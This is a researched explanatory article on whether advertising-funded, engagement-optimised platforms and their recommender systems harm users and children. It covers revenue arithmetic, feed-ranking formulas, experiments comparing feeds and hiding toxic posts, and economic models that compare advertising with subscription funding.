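# Do engagement-driven business models steer technology away from what benefits children and society?

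## What are engagement-driven platforms, and what are they accused of?

An engagement-driven platform is an online service that its owner builds and adjusts to increase engagement, which is measured by time spent, clicks, likes, comments, shares and return visits. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat are the usual examples. Users pay nothing, and most of the funding comes from advertisers, who pay for some of the users' attention. Software called a recommender system chooses and orders what each user sees, usually by predicting what that user will do next. Critics say this business model pushes companies to hold users' attention whether or not the users benefit, diverts effort from more useful technology, and harms children most. Defenders reply that it has given billions of people, many of them poor, free services they value.

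### How attention becomes revenue

Advertising revenue is the product of four numbers:

revenue = users × time per user × ads per unit of time × price per ad

*Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) uses a profit model with the same four terms, but the platform can set them separately for each kind of user and add up the results. The number of ads per unit of time depends on the ad load, which is the share of what a user sees that is advertising. In the Facebook feeds recorded for the study, ad load averaged about 13%, or one ad in every eight items, and some people got far more ads than others.

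Suppose a platform has 10 million daily users, each of whom spends 30 minutes a day on it and sees one ad a minute. If advertisers pay half a cent per ad, the platform earns 10,000,000 × 30 × 1 × $0.005 = $1.5 million a day, or about $548 million a year. If a redesign then keeps each user there five minutes longer a day, the platform earns another $250,000 a day, or about $91 million a year, with no new users. The extra time is worth two and a half cents a day per person, so small gains in time are worth pursuing only on a very large platform.

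The inputs are made up, but the result of about $55 per user per year is close to the real figure. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reported $196.2 billion of advertising revenue for 2025 and 3.58 billion daily users that December, which is also about $55 per user. Advertising made up 97.6% of its total revenue. The share was the same in the third quarter of 2026, when advertising brought in $63.06 billion of $64.60 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings* (2026).

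A single ad is cheap because it rarely works. Marketing researchers Proserpio and Wilbur cite an analysis of 563 advertising experiments on Facebook in which at least 997 of every 1,000 people who saw a typical campaign's ads did not respond to them. A business that makes its money from such ads therefore needs a large amount of people's attention.

The example is a simplification. The thirty-fifth ad of the day may persuade less than the first, and advertisers have budgets, so an extra minute probably brings in less revenue than the average minute. Time is also only one of the four terms. Meta's ad revenue grew 26% in the third quarter of 2026 because it showed 10% more ads and charged 14% more for each, so higher prices contributed more to the growth than extra ads did. In the second quarter, Meta (2026) reported showing 14% more ads than a year earlier, while daily users grew only 3%.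 Each person must have seen roughly a tenth more ads, by staying longer, by being shown more ads per minute, or both, but Meta did not report how much each contributed.

### What children bring in

Platforms do not publish what they earn from minors. In *Social media platforms generate billions of dollars in revenue from U.S. youth*, Raffoul, Ward and colleagues (2023) made what they believe is the first outside estimate. They combined surveys of who uses six platforms and for how long with a market-research firm's projections of each platform's US advertising revenue. They estimated that the platforms earned nearly $11 billion in ad revenue from US users under 18 in 2022, including over $2 billion from children aged 12 and under. By their estimate, minors accounted for 41% of US ad revenue at Snapchat, 35% at TikTok, 27% at YouTube and 16% at Instagram, but only about 2% at Facebook and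 Twitter.

For lack of data, the model treats a minute of a child's time as worth the same as a minute of an adult's. Thirteen-year-olds have less to spend, so advertisers may well pay less to reach them, in which case these figures are too high. In February 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified in a Los Angeles trial over social media and children that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue, according to the Daily Journal. Part of the gap between 16% and 1% arises because the first is a share of one app's US revenue and the second is a share of all Meta's advertising revenue. But the dollar amounts also conflict, and nobody outside Meta can resolve the difference. One percent of Meta's 2025 advertising revenue is about $2 billion, while Raffoul and colleagues estimated that US teenagers on Instagram alone brought in $4 billion in 2022.

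Current revenue may also understate teenagers' value to a platform, because they may keep using it as adults. California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* describes a 2018 internal presentation that found people who joined Facebook at 11 had nearly four times the long-term retention of people who joined at 20. The presentation suggested that to do well with teenagers, "we must bring them in as tweens". Zuckerberg said the plaintiff's side had misconstrued the document. *Teens Worth $270 Each To Facebook, NM Jury Hears* (Salvatore, 2026) reports that a marketing professor told the jury in a separate New Mexico trial that Meta had put a young teenager's value to Facebook at $270. That is about five years of revenue from an average user today, so the figure presumably includes expected future revenue.

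### Where the complaint came from

The idea that attention is scarce is older than the web. In a 1971 essay (excerpted at length on the blog Conversable Economist, 2015), the economist Herbert Simon argued that abundant information makes attention scarce, much as abundant rabbits make lettuce scarce, because information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the recipient. Simon suggested that his friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them with their reading time included. He was writing about how to design organisations and their information systems, but the same calculation applies directly to a service that is free to use.

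Advertising entered the argument in 1998, when Sergey Brin and Larry Page warned that advertising-funded search engines would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". The warning appeared in an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the paper that introduced Google. Proserpio and Wilbur quote it alongside the $72.5 billion that Google took in from advertising in the last quarter of 2024. But the warning was about whose interests a search engine would serve and had little to do with holding people's attention, since a search engine can do very well by sending its users away quickly.

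The complaint in its present form dates from the 2010s and comes mainly from Tristan Harris, a designer at Google. In 2013 he circulated a slide deck among his colleagues, which Marsden reproduces in *Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing (deck and transcript)*. Harris listed human weaknesses that products can exploit. For instance, people are bad at predicting how long something will take, so they open a notification to look at one photo and spend twenty minutes. Unpredictable rewards are the hardest to give up, and he argued that inboxes and endless feeds rely on them as slot machines do. Since successful products compete by exploiting these weaknesses, no company can stop alone without losing ground. Harris thought Google was unusually well placed to act because its main business was answering searches and letting people get on with their lives.

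His evidence was weaker than his reasoning, because the slide about children losing the ability to focus relied on the number of text messages teenagers sent, and texting does not depend on advertising. His idea still spread. In the talk *An ethical attention economy*, Harris (2015) proposed a certificate for products that would measure "Time Well Spent" instead of time spent. He left Google, built a campaign under that name and then co-founded the Center for Humane Technology. Voices of VR's *Ethical Design of Humane Technology with Tristan Harris* credits the campaign with iPhone and Android features that help people manage their phone use.

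### Five claims

Critics usually present the complaint whole. Karen Middleton, who teaches marketing at the University of Portsmouth, goes in a few paragraphs of a 2026 article from advertising revenue to attention, from attention to recommendation, and from there to children seeing violent and self-harm material. Taken apart, and with the wider charge about innovation added, the argument has five claims in it:

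1. Platforms' revenue depends on attention.
2. Companies therefore tune their systems for engagement.
3. What raises engagement departs from what is good for users.
4. The business model changes which technologies get built, as well as what existing ones show.
5. All this affects children more than adults.

It is quite possible to accept the first two and see nothing wrong.

Revenue depends on attention almost by arithmetic, and Meta lists its ability to maintain "engagement levels" among the risks to its business. How closely revenue tracks attention is still an open question. If a platform let time per user fall for several years and made up the money with better-matched, more expensive ads, that would be evidence against a close link, while revenue that fell along with users' hours would be evidence for one.

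Rajendra-Nicolucci and Zuckerman point out that people who stay on a platform longer see more ads and also reveal more about themselves, which makes the ads easier to target. This gives companies a motive to tune their platforms for engagement, but proof that they do so would have to come from inside the companies, in the form of written targets for time spent, ranking formulas that weigh predicted clicks and minutes, or improvements that managers dropped because use went down. Changes that a company kept even though they reduced use would be evidence against the accusation. Education Week's *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids’ Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles that his company once had goals for time spent and deliberately moved to goals for usefulness. He added a "basic assumption" that people use a thing more if it is valuable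 to them. If he is right, time spent will rise whether a company pursues value or time spent itself, so we can't tell from usage figures alone which one it is pursuing.

Much therefore depends on whether what keeps users engaged differs from what is good for them. Economists call what people's behaviour suggests they want their revealed preference, and what they say they want their stated preference. Zuckerberg's assumption relies on revealed preference. Harris's list of weaknesses gives reasons not to rely on it, at least for some kinds of behaviour. The claim that engagement differs from users' good gains support if people say they do not want what the feed shows them based on their behaviour, or if people whom researchers randomly assign to cut down end up better off. It loses support if those people feel no different, or if users who try a calmer feed go back to the old one and are content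 with it. Engagement could also be good for users only up to a point. Half an hour a day might be good for someone and the next five minutes bad, and in the worked example the platform earns the same from each of those minutes.

The claim about what gets built is the hardest to test, because the best evidence would be products that nobody made. Researchers can look for indirect signs, such as whether investment shifts when a rule change makes advertising less profitable for some firms but not others. If companies funded by subscriptions built much the same feeds and autoplaying videos, advertising would be a poor explanation for them.

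Middleton expects larger effects on children because their habits and emotional responses are still forming and they are more sensitive to social comparison. The direct test is whether the same exposure affects a 13-year-old more than a 30-year-old. Revenue from children doesn't answer that question, because a system that engineers tuned entirely on adults could still harm a child, and high revenue from children would show a motive without showing harm.

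### The case for free services

Even a small subscription fee excludes people who cannot or will not pay it. Advertising lets platforms charge users nothing, so a child in a poor family can use the same video library and search engine as a child in a rich one. Advertisers also pay less to reach people in lower-income countries, as Sherwood News notes, so richer users in effect cover part of the cost for poorer ones. Social platforms also become more valuable to their users as more people join, so a fee that drove some people away would make the service worse for those who stayed. Rajendra-Nicolucci and Zuckerman, who criticize the model, grant that this network effect makes advertising a good fit for social media.

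Ads also seem to be a small burden on people's attention, judging by how they behave. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited 1,810 American Facebook users to install a browser extension. For one group, the extension cut the number of ads by 82%, but those users spent only 6% more time on the site and asked for about the same amount of money as other users to give up Facebook for four weeks. For another group, the extension replaced each person's ads with ads meant for someone else. Those users spent 13% less time on the site in the long run, which suggests that people get some benefit from well-matched ads. The researchers used these results to simulate an ad-free Facebook that charged a fee. It made about the same profit but left users with less consumer surplus, the value people get from a service beyond what they pay for it.

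Survey evidence is slightly more favorable to subscriptions. WhatsApp users in *On the Willingness to Pay for social media/messenger services* said they would pay on average €1.66 a month for a social media service and €2.43 for a messenger if the company took money instead of data. The study puts Meta's revenue at about €3 per user per month and concludes that charging could even be lucrative. But these are averages, and any fee would drive away the users who valued the service at less. In the Facebook simulations, only about 17% of users chose to pay when a free version with ads was also available.

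Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues note that their finding holds the quality of the content constant, while critics complain that advertising changes the content. Both could be right if ads are a cheap way to fund a given feed but a bad influence on which feed the company decides to make. Their measure of surplus also assumes that people's choices reflect their interests, which is in dispute. And they ran the experiment on the desktop version of Facebook, a platform that gets about 2% of its US advertising revenue from minors, so it provides little evidence about whether children get a good bargain.

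## How do recommender systems optimise for engagement, and do users want the result?

Someone who opens Facebook or X has time to read perhaps a few dozen of the thousands of posts the service could show. Social platforms used to put the newest posts from the accounts a person followed at the top, but most now rank posts by prediction.

### How a feed gets its order

A recommender system first gathers candidate posts, usually including recent ones from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. It then estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each post. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 used ten such predictions. These included whether the user would retweet the post, reply to it, watch its video or linger on it for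 at least two minutes. TikTok reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

A formula then turns the predictions into a single number for each post:

score = Σ weight × predicted probability

The post with the highest score goes at the top. The company chooses the weights, and so decides how many likes a reply is worth.

Suppose a platform ranks posts using a weight of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and 5 for a two-minute stay. One candidate post is a quarrel about a local school closing, and the other is a parent's guide to applying to the remaining schools.

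| | Weight | Quarrel: probability | Quarrel: points | Guide: probability | Guide: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Reply | 10 | 4% | 0.40 | 1% | 0.10 |
| Two-minute stay | 5 | 10% | 0.50 | 8% | 0.40 |
| **Engagement score** | | | **0.95** | | **0.60** |
| "Worth my time" | 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 60% | 0.60 |
| **Score with survey term** | | | **1.15** | | **1.20** |

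The quarrel scores much higher than the guide on engagement alone, although the user is twice as likely to like the guide as the quarrel. If the platform also asks a sample of users whether particular posts were worth their time, trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and adds that prediction to the score with a weight of 1, the guide ranks first.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the ranking depends on the weight given to the survey term. With a weight of 0.5, the quarrel would still rank first, by 1.05 to 0.90, and the order changes only above 0.875. A company could therefore truthfully say that it ranks posts partly by what users value while showing them almost the same feed as before. Outsiders can rarely check this because companies seldom publish their ranking code, though Twitter released some of its code in 2023.

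Companies adjust the weights, and much else in their products, by experiment. They give a new version to a random group of users, compare that group with other users, and keep the change if the target metrics go up. Milli and colleagues describe retention, meaning whether users keep coming back, as a target of these tests. If a company keeps ten changes in a year and each adds half a percent to time spent, people end the year spending about 5% more time on the service, even if nobody decided that they should. A company can also keep a change without knowing why it worked. For example, a video that starts by itself can pass the test because people enjoy it or because they are slow to stop it.

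### Why behaviour can mislead

This procedure relies on revealed preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the problem with an example of a party. A guest eats nearly all of a bowl of potato chips, and a host who only wants to please refills it. The guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. If it had held salad, refilling it might have been right.

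In their mathematical model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, which share one record of behaviour. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. If a post appeals to it, the user moves on to the next post without considering whether to stop. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account that the visit may last too long.

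Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is what the user could have gained by spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the probability, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that a post appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

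On average the reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) posts and gains v − W from each. After that the user carries on until a post fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each of them costs the user W. Adding the two stretches together gives:

posts per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

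Moreishness raises the first number and lowers the second. Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, and let the platform find steadily more moreish posts that are otherwise no better:

| Moreishness (p) | Posts per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 20 | 0 |

In this example, engagement has doubled but the user no longer benefits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the platform can change only moreishness, the level that maximises session length always leaves the user with zero benefit. If the platform increases moreishness any further, visiting makes the user worse off, so they stop coming. The model can therefore explain why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

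A company that saw only session lengths could not tell this from an improvement. If it had instead found posts that held the reflective self's interest for longer, q might have risen from 0.9 to 0.95 while p stayed at zero. Sessions would again have grown from 10 posts to 20, but the user's benefit would have risen from 10 to 20.

Real content is probably a mixture, since things that are hard to put down are often good as well. If the value of a post in the same example rises from 2 towards 3 as moreishness rises from 0 towards 1, the user does best with sessions of about 12 posts, for a benefit of nearly 15. Up to that length, longer sessions are better for both the company and the user. Beyond it, engagement keeps growing until sessions reach about 30 posts, but the user's benefit falls back to zero.

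The platform in this model tries to make its users happy, but fails because it assumes that users who stay longer are happier. The result therefore doesn't depend on advertising or greed. It does assume that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, which a person who enjoys wasting an evening might dispute, and that users can judge in advance what a visit is worth to them. The proof shows that engagement and welfare can diverge in this way, but not how often they do on real platforms.

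### What people say about the posts they get

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's engagement ranking showed people tweets they wanted, in a February 2023 study of 806 adult users in the United States. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to be shown tweets like it.

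Sorting by date is a weak baseline because it uses no information about a person's tastes except whom they follow. Twitter had found in its own randomised tests that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. Yet Milli and colleagues found that users rated the tweets it chose only 0.06 standard deviations (SD) higher than the newest ones. The SD measures how much ratings vary, and researchers conventionally treat even 0.2 SD as a small difference.

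Overall, users preferred the engagement-ranked feed to one sorted by date, but only slightly, which is surprising given how much prediction goes into the ranking. For political tweets, they preferred sorting by date, by 0.18 SD. The political tweets that the engagement ranking chose were much angrier (0.75 SD) and more likely to express hostility towards a rival political side (0.24 SD), and people felt worse about their political opponents after reading them. Across all tweets, readers reported slightly more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

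The researchers then re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's own answers. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side hardly changed. It seems that people who think carefully about what they want to read may ask for an echo chamber. However, the pool of tweets was very small and about half came from the engagement ranking, so it may have held few civil tweets from opponents. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the study captured a single moment in each person's feed.

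A much smaller experiment suggests the same for news. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, gave young Americans one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and respond as they normally would. The participants then saw eight similar posts and were asked to divide ten coins according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to posts from reliable sources, but their clicks showed no such preference.

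Twenty of them, aged 19 to 24, then built a feed from 15 posts for an imaginary user, such as a young activist or a young conservative. The order they chose differed more from a ranking by total likes, comments and shares than a random order did. Their feeds kept a fair mixture of political views, unlike the re-sorted tweets in the Twitter study.

These results are easy to overinterpret. Kim and colleagues excluded people who showed no gap between clicks and coins, because they wanted to learn how users explain the gap, so the study cannot show how common it is. They also used the same engagement ranking for everyone, whereas a real platform would have personalised it. Finally, people arranging a feed for an imaginary 18-year-old may choose more worthwhile content than they would for themselves.

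### Toxic posts and time spent

If some unwelcome content holds people's attention, hiding it should reduce use. Economists who had also run the Facebook ad-hiding experiment tested this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues, 2022). They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After a baseline period, the extension hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group for six weeks, without telling them when it started. It counted a text as toxic if software predicted that at least three in ten human judges would find it rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. The extension hid about 7% of what the group would have seen.

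The doctoral thesis *Essays on Economics of Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2025) reports that an index of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 SD. Time on Facebook fell by 9.2%, or 1.3 minutes a day, and people saw 27% fewer ads there. A rough estimate from ad prices put the lost revenue at $440 in total, or about 60 cents per participant over the six weeks.

People whose feeds the extension had filtered shifted some of their time to related sites where it did not work, such as Reddit, spending an extra 1.8 minutes a day there. This fits Harris's argument that a company that holds back alone will lose ground to its competitors. Their own posts were also less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, so a platform that removed toxic material might reduce it by more than the amount it removed.

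People can click on toxic posts out of disgusted curiosity as well as amusement. The economists ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, in which those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments, even though clicking earned them nothing. The researchers then asked how much money participants would want for a later task that involved reading similar posts. There were signs that participants wanted more money to read hateful posts, which suggests that they found them unpleasant. They asked for no more than usual to read posts that merely contained swearing, and they found those posts more entertaining than the clean versions.

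Hiding toxic posts worsened people's mental health in a newer experiment by some of the same researchers. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of using a similar extension on Facebook, X and Reddit with 664 adults, also for six weeks. Among people for whom it hid toxic posts, symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse by 0.15 SD, the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points, and loneliness rose by 0.34 SD. Mental health did not change when the extension hid the same share of posts at random, so a disrupted feed can't explain the result.

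The researchers' best explanation is that toxic posts often come from people in the user's own circle or political side, and that hiding them also hides what those people are arguing about. The harm was larger for people who saw more posts from peers and close to zero for people who mostly used Reddit, where communities form around topics more than friendships. The result is surprising and comes from one study, so it needs to be replicated. For now, it is a strong reason not to assume that a post is bad for its readers because it is rude and holds their attention.

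### What happens when people switch feeds

Ratings of single posts may not show how a feed affects someone over several weeks. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran an experiment on this in the summer of 2023, without X's help (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people.

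Switching X users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. About 82% of them used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which might be chance. Neither switch significantly affected users' wellbeing.

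That last finding fits neither side's view well. If people use the algorithmic feed more because it serves them better, seven weeks of it might have left them slightly more satisfied with their lives, and if it wastes their time, slightly less. But a survey of life satisfaction can miss small effects. X is a small part of most people's lives, and an effect too small for the survey to detect could still matter across hundreds of millions of users.

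Posts in the algorithmic feed had on average nearly five times as many likes as posts in the chronological one. Entertainment accounts supplied 52% of posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with 42% in the chronological feed, and news organisations supplied 11%, compared with 27%. The algorithm also favoured conservative posts and political activists. Turning it on moved people's opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but turning it off did not move them back.

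Gauthier and colleagues think part of the reason is that people had begun to follow accounts the algorithm showed them, and kept following them afterwards. If they are right, people's behaviour can't be treated as a plain record of their tastes, because the ranking helps to form the tastes it later measures. The comparison with a chronological feed is also harder to interpret, since earlier recommendations will have influenced whom a person follows. The explanation is uncertain, though, because people who had actively chosen the chronological feed may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not observe.

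### Surveys, retention and coming back

Companies can reply that they do not rely on clicks alone. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many platforms already use predictions of users' survey answers in ranking, and that this can improve retention. If they are right, many platforms do ask users what they want, and a company that cares about next year's revenue has a financial reason to satisfy them. Feeds designed to reduce political hostility do not always reduce use, either. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), such feeds slightly lowered use of Facebook and Reddit but raised use of X.

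Still, platforms have far fewer survey answers than clicks, which makes the answers harder to predict, and Milli and colleagues judge that they play a minimal part in ranking today. With so little weight given to survey answers, the quarrel would still have ranked first in the example of the two school posts.

Retention is a better target than minutes per session, because a feed that people come to resent should eventually lose them. But retention can stay high until long after the feed has become less useful. In the model with two selves, a user keeps coming back as long as a visit has any benefit. A company tracking only return visits would see nothing wrong as that benefit fell from 10 to 1, and would then lose the user suddenly. If the company had tested the change and ended the test a week before the user left, the change would have looked like a success.

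For the same reason, the fact that people return to feeds they complain about proves less than it seems to. It is some evidence that they get something from the feeds, and anyone who thinks feeds only harm adults ought to explain why they return. But it is not evidence that the last twenty minutes of a visit were worthwhile, or that people would not prefer a different feed with the same friends in it. The evidence is weaker still if people open the app out of habit, because the model assumes that the reflective self makes that decision.

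Surveys can mislead too. People lose nothing by answering inaccurately, and some give the answer that sounds respectable, which is partly why economists have tended to trust behaviour more. But someone who says he wants more science in his feed and then watches football clips may be tired rather than weak-willed. Choices people make before they see any posts might be a fairer guide to what they want than either clicks or surveys. About a quarter of the participants in the X experiment had already chosen the chronological feed. The others were on the default, and we can't tell how many preferred it and how many had never looked for the setting to change it.

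Recommendations also help people find things they like, and a large catalogue would be hard to use without them. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) used the viewing of two million Netflix users to estimate that showing everyone the most popular titles would cut engagement by 12%. Most of the authors worked at Netflix, where viewers pay a subscription. The researchers treat engagement as a good indicator of whether customers will be satisfied and stay, but they avoid making precise claims about how much the recommendations are worth to viewers.

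## Is advertising the cause, or would any business model do the same?

Netflix gets most of its money from subscriptions, but it arranges its catalogue by predicting what each viewer will watch, much as Facebook arranges its feed. Advertising therefore can't be the only reason companies build such systems. Researchers can't assign business models to platforms at random, so economists have mostly used mathematical models to study how much the choice of business model matters. Their results differ on where the harm comes from.

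### What an extra minute is worth

The simplest model is in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024). A platform chooses how much harmful content to show, where harmful content makes the service worth less to users but makes them want to stay longer. If the platform is funded by advertising, it earns money for every minute users stay, so harmful content can be profitable when the extra minutes outweigh the loss of users who leave. If it is funded by subscriptions, it has no reason to show harmful content, because the fee is the same however long users stay and such content lowers the fee they are willing to pay.

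Suppose a service is worth $8 a month to a user. A new feature, such as an endless feed of clips, keeps her on it for another 300 minutes a month but makes it worth only $6 to her. If each minute brings in one cent from advertisers, an advertising-funded firm gains $3 a month. The most a subscription-funded firm could charge her falls by $2. The price of ads hardly affects the advertising-funded firm's decision to add the feature. At a tenth of a cent per minute, it would still gain 30 cents even though the service is worth $2 less to her, because she will keep using a free service as long as it is worth anything to her.

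The contrast between advertising and subscriptions weakens if users benefit from each other's activity. In an appendix, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues model a service whose value depends on how much time everyone spends there. Harmful content still directly makes the service worse for each user, but it also makes the other users more active. Suppose everyone's extra 300 minutes produce posts and replies worth $2.50 a month to each user. The service with the feature is then worth $8.50, and a subscription-funded firm will add it too. The appendix shows that this can happen when harmful content raises total engagement and the user base is large and not very sensitive to price. A dominant social network fits that description better than a video library.

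Users in that example are better off overall, so it isn't clear that the firm has wronged them. The model leaves out a worse case because it treats the value of staying away as constant. If the feature leads a teenager's friends to use the service more, staying away may become $3 a month worse for her. She would then pay up to $9 for a service that is worth only $6 to her, and her fee would be as poor a guide to her welfare as the minutes she spends on it.

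The evidence only partly supports the model. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that hiding toxic posts reduced time spent, but in the later experiment hiding such posts worsened people's mental health, so it is doubtful that toxic posts are harmful in the model's sense. The model also depends on people knowing what a service is worth to them. A company that charges a fee loses revenue only for the harm that the payer notices. If the user in the example slept badly because of the clips but blamed her schoolwork, she would keep paying $8. When a parent pays and a child watches, the fee depends on what the parent notices.

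### Ads that people trust too much

In *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025) blame the ads themselves. In their model, ads give users real information about whether a product will suit them, but some users overestimate how reliable that information is.

For example, suppose a skin cream suits 30% of users. Its ad appeals to all of them, but also to 40% of the people the cream doesn't suit. A sophisticated user who finds the ad appealing will estimate the chance that the cream suits her at 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40), or about 52%. A naive user takes the ad's appeal as proof that the cream suits her. If a suitable cream is worth $50 and an unsuitable one nothing, the naive user will pay up to $50 and the sophisticated one up to about $26.

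Acemoglu and colleagues first let the platform choose between a free service with ads and a paid service without them. Unless naive users are almost as careful as sophisticated ones, the platform chooses ads and shows so many that sophisticated users stay away. Naive users are worse off than if the platform didn't exist, because they buy too many products that don't suit them. Sophisticated users are worse off too, because naive users' demand lets the seller raise its price for everyone. If the platform can offer several plans, it puts naive users on one with many ads and charges sophisticated users a fee, and the overall harm grows.

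Competition doesn't solve the problem in this model. Two sellers of identical products would normally undercut each other until neither made a profit, but ads lead different people to prefer different sellers, so both can charge more. Naive users also have less reason to switch to a rival platform with fewer ads, because they overvalue the ads.

This is a serious charge against advertising, but it differs from the usual one, that advertising makes feeds harder to stop using. The model can't test that claim because it fixes the total time each person spends on the platform. The charge may matter for children if they are more likely than adults to take an ad at face value, though the model doesn't include age. In one extension, naive users learn from disappointing purchases, which may reduce the harm but doesn't eliminate it.

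### Competition for limited time

Economists usually expect competition to help users. In *Economic Policy for Digital Attention Intermediaries*, a report commissioned by the mobile industry association GSMA, Peitz (2020) explains that platforms competing for people's time should show fewer annoying ads and offer better content. But he adds that when attention is scarce, society may be better off with fewer platforms.

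*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) shows how this can happen. In its model, each platform chooses how addictive to be. Making a service more addictive lowers the value of joining it but makes each additional minute on it more tempting. The user decides which platforms to join, knowing how addictive they are, and then divides a limited amount of time among them.

If the user has little time and there is only one platform, she will spend all her time there anyway, so the platform gains nothing by being addictive. If there are two, each can gain time only by taking it from the other, so both become more addictive. When the user has plenty of time, competition makes platforms less addictive. A single platform can then make itself so addictive that joining is barely worthwhile, but a rival limits this by giving the user an alternative.

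Ichihashi and Kim illustrate this with a formula in which spending time *a* on a platform with addictiveness *d* gives a benefit of 1 − e^−(a − d), and each unit of time costs the user 0.5. Solving it for two amounts of available time gives:

| Time available | Number of platforms | Addictiveness | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
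| 1.0 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The units are arbitrary, but adding a second platform makes the user worse off in the first case and better off in the second. The first case assumes that a platform with nothing to gain from being addictive will choose not to be, which seems reasonable if addictive features cost money to build. Ichihashi and Kim show that if these features cost enough, the platforms would profit more under a cap that applied to all of them. That may be why a company would prefer settlement terms that depend on its rivals.

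In this model, if platforms charge a flat fee instead of selling users' attention, none of them is addictive, however many there are. Competition therefore makes services more addictive only because platforms earn money from the time users spend on them.

Even so, users can be better off with the free, addictive services. If a user gives up nothing by spending time on the platforms and has 0.5 units of it, two free platforms give her a net benefit of 0.36, compared with 0.34 from two paid ones. The paid services are better, but their fees exceed what the improvement is worth to her. Each free platform has to offer her more to make her join because its rival is addictive, and she would get a lot out of spending the extra time there if she skipped the first.

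### What if ads are a good deal?

The best evidence in favour of advertising is an experiment that hid 82% of ads from a group of Facebook users, who spent only 6% more time there. The increase was about 0.65 minutes a day, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues could not rule out chance in their main analysis. They estimate that cutting ads by 1% raises time on the site by about 0.07%, or 0.16% by another method. They cite an experiment that removed ads for a random 0.5% of all Facebook users for nine years, including on phones, and found a similar figure of 0.094%. The ad-free group also did not take much time away from rival platforms.

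To simulate a subscription-funded Facebook, the researchers assumed, based on an earlier study, that people would pay 5% of the amount they had asked for to give it up. Someone who wanted $100 to leave would pay $5 to stay. They also used data from an Instagram experiment to account for the service becoming less valuable as other people left. The subscription brought in more money per remaining user but drove many users away, so it was no more profitable than ads. When the researchers let users choose between ads and a fee, neither profits nor consumer surplus changed much, because few people paid.

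The 5% figure is a rough guess, and the profit result depends on it. If people would pay 10%, subscriptions would look more profitable. The finding that users are better off with ads is more robust. Participants valued Facebook about the same with and without ads, so charging them for the same feed would make them worse off whatever the percentage.

But this assumes that the feed is the same either way, and critics say that advertising makes it worse. In the earlier example, the free service with the endless feed is worth $6 to the user, and the paid service without the endless feed is worth $8 minus the fee. She is better off paying only if the fee is below $2. If the fee is $5, the paid service leaves her with $3, half of what she gets from the free one. So advertising could make feeds worse and still leave most users better off.

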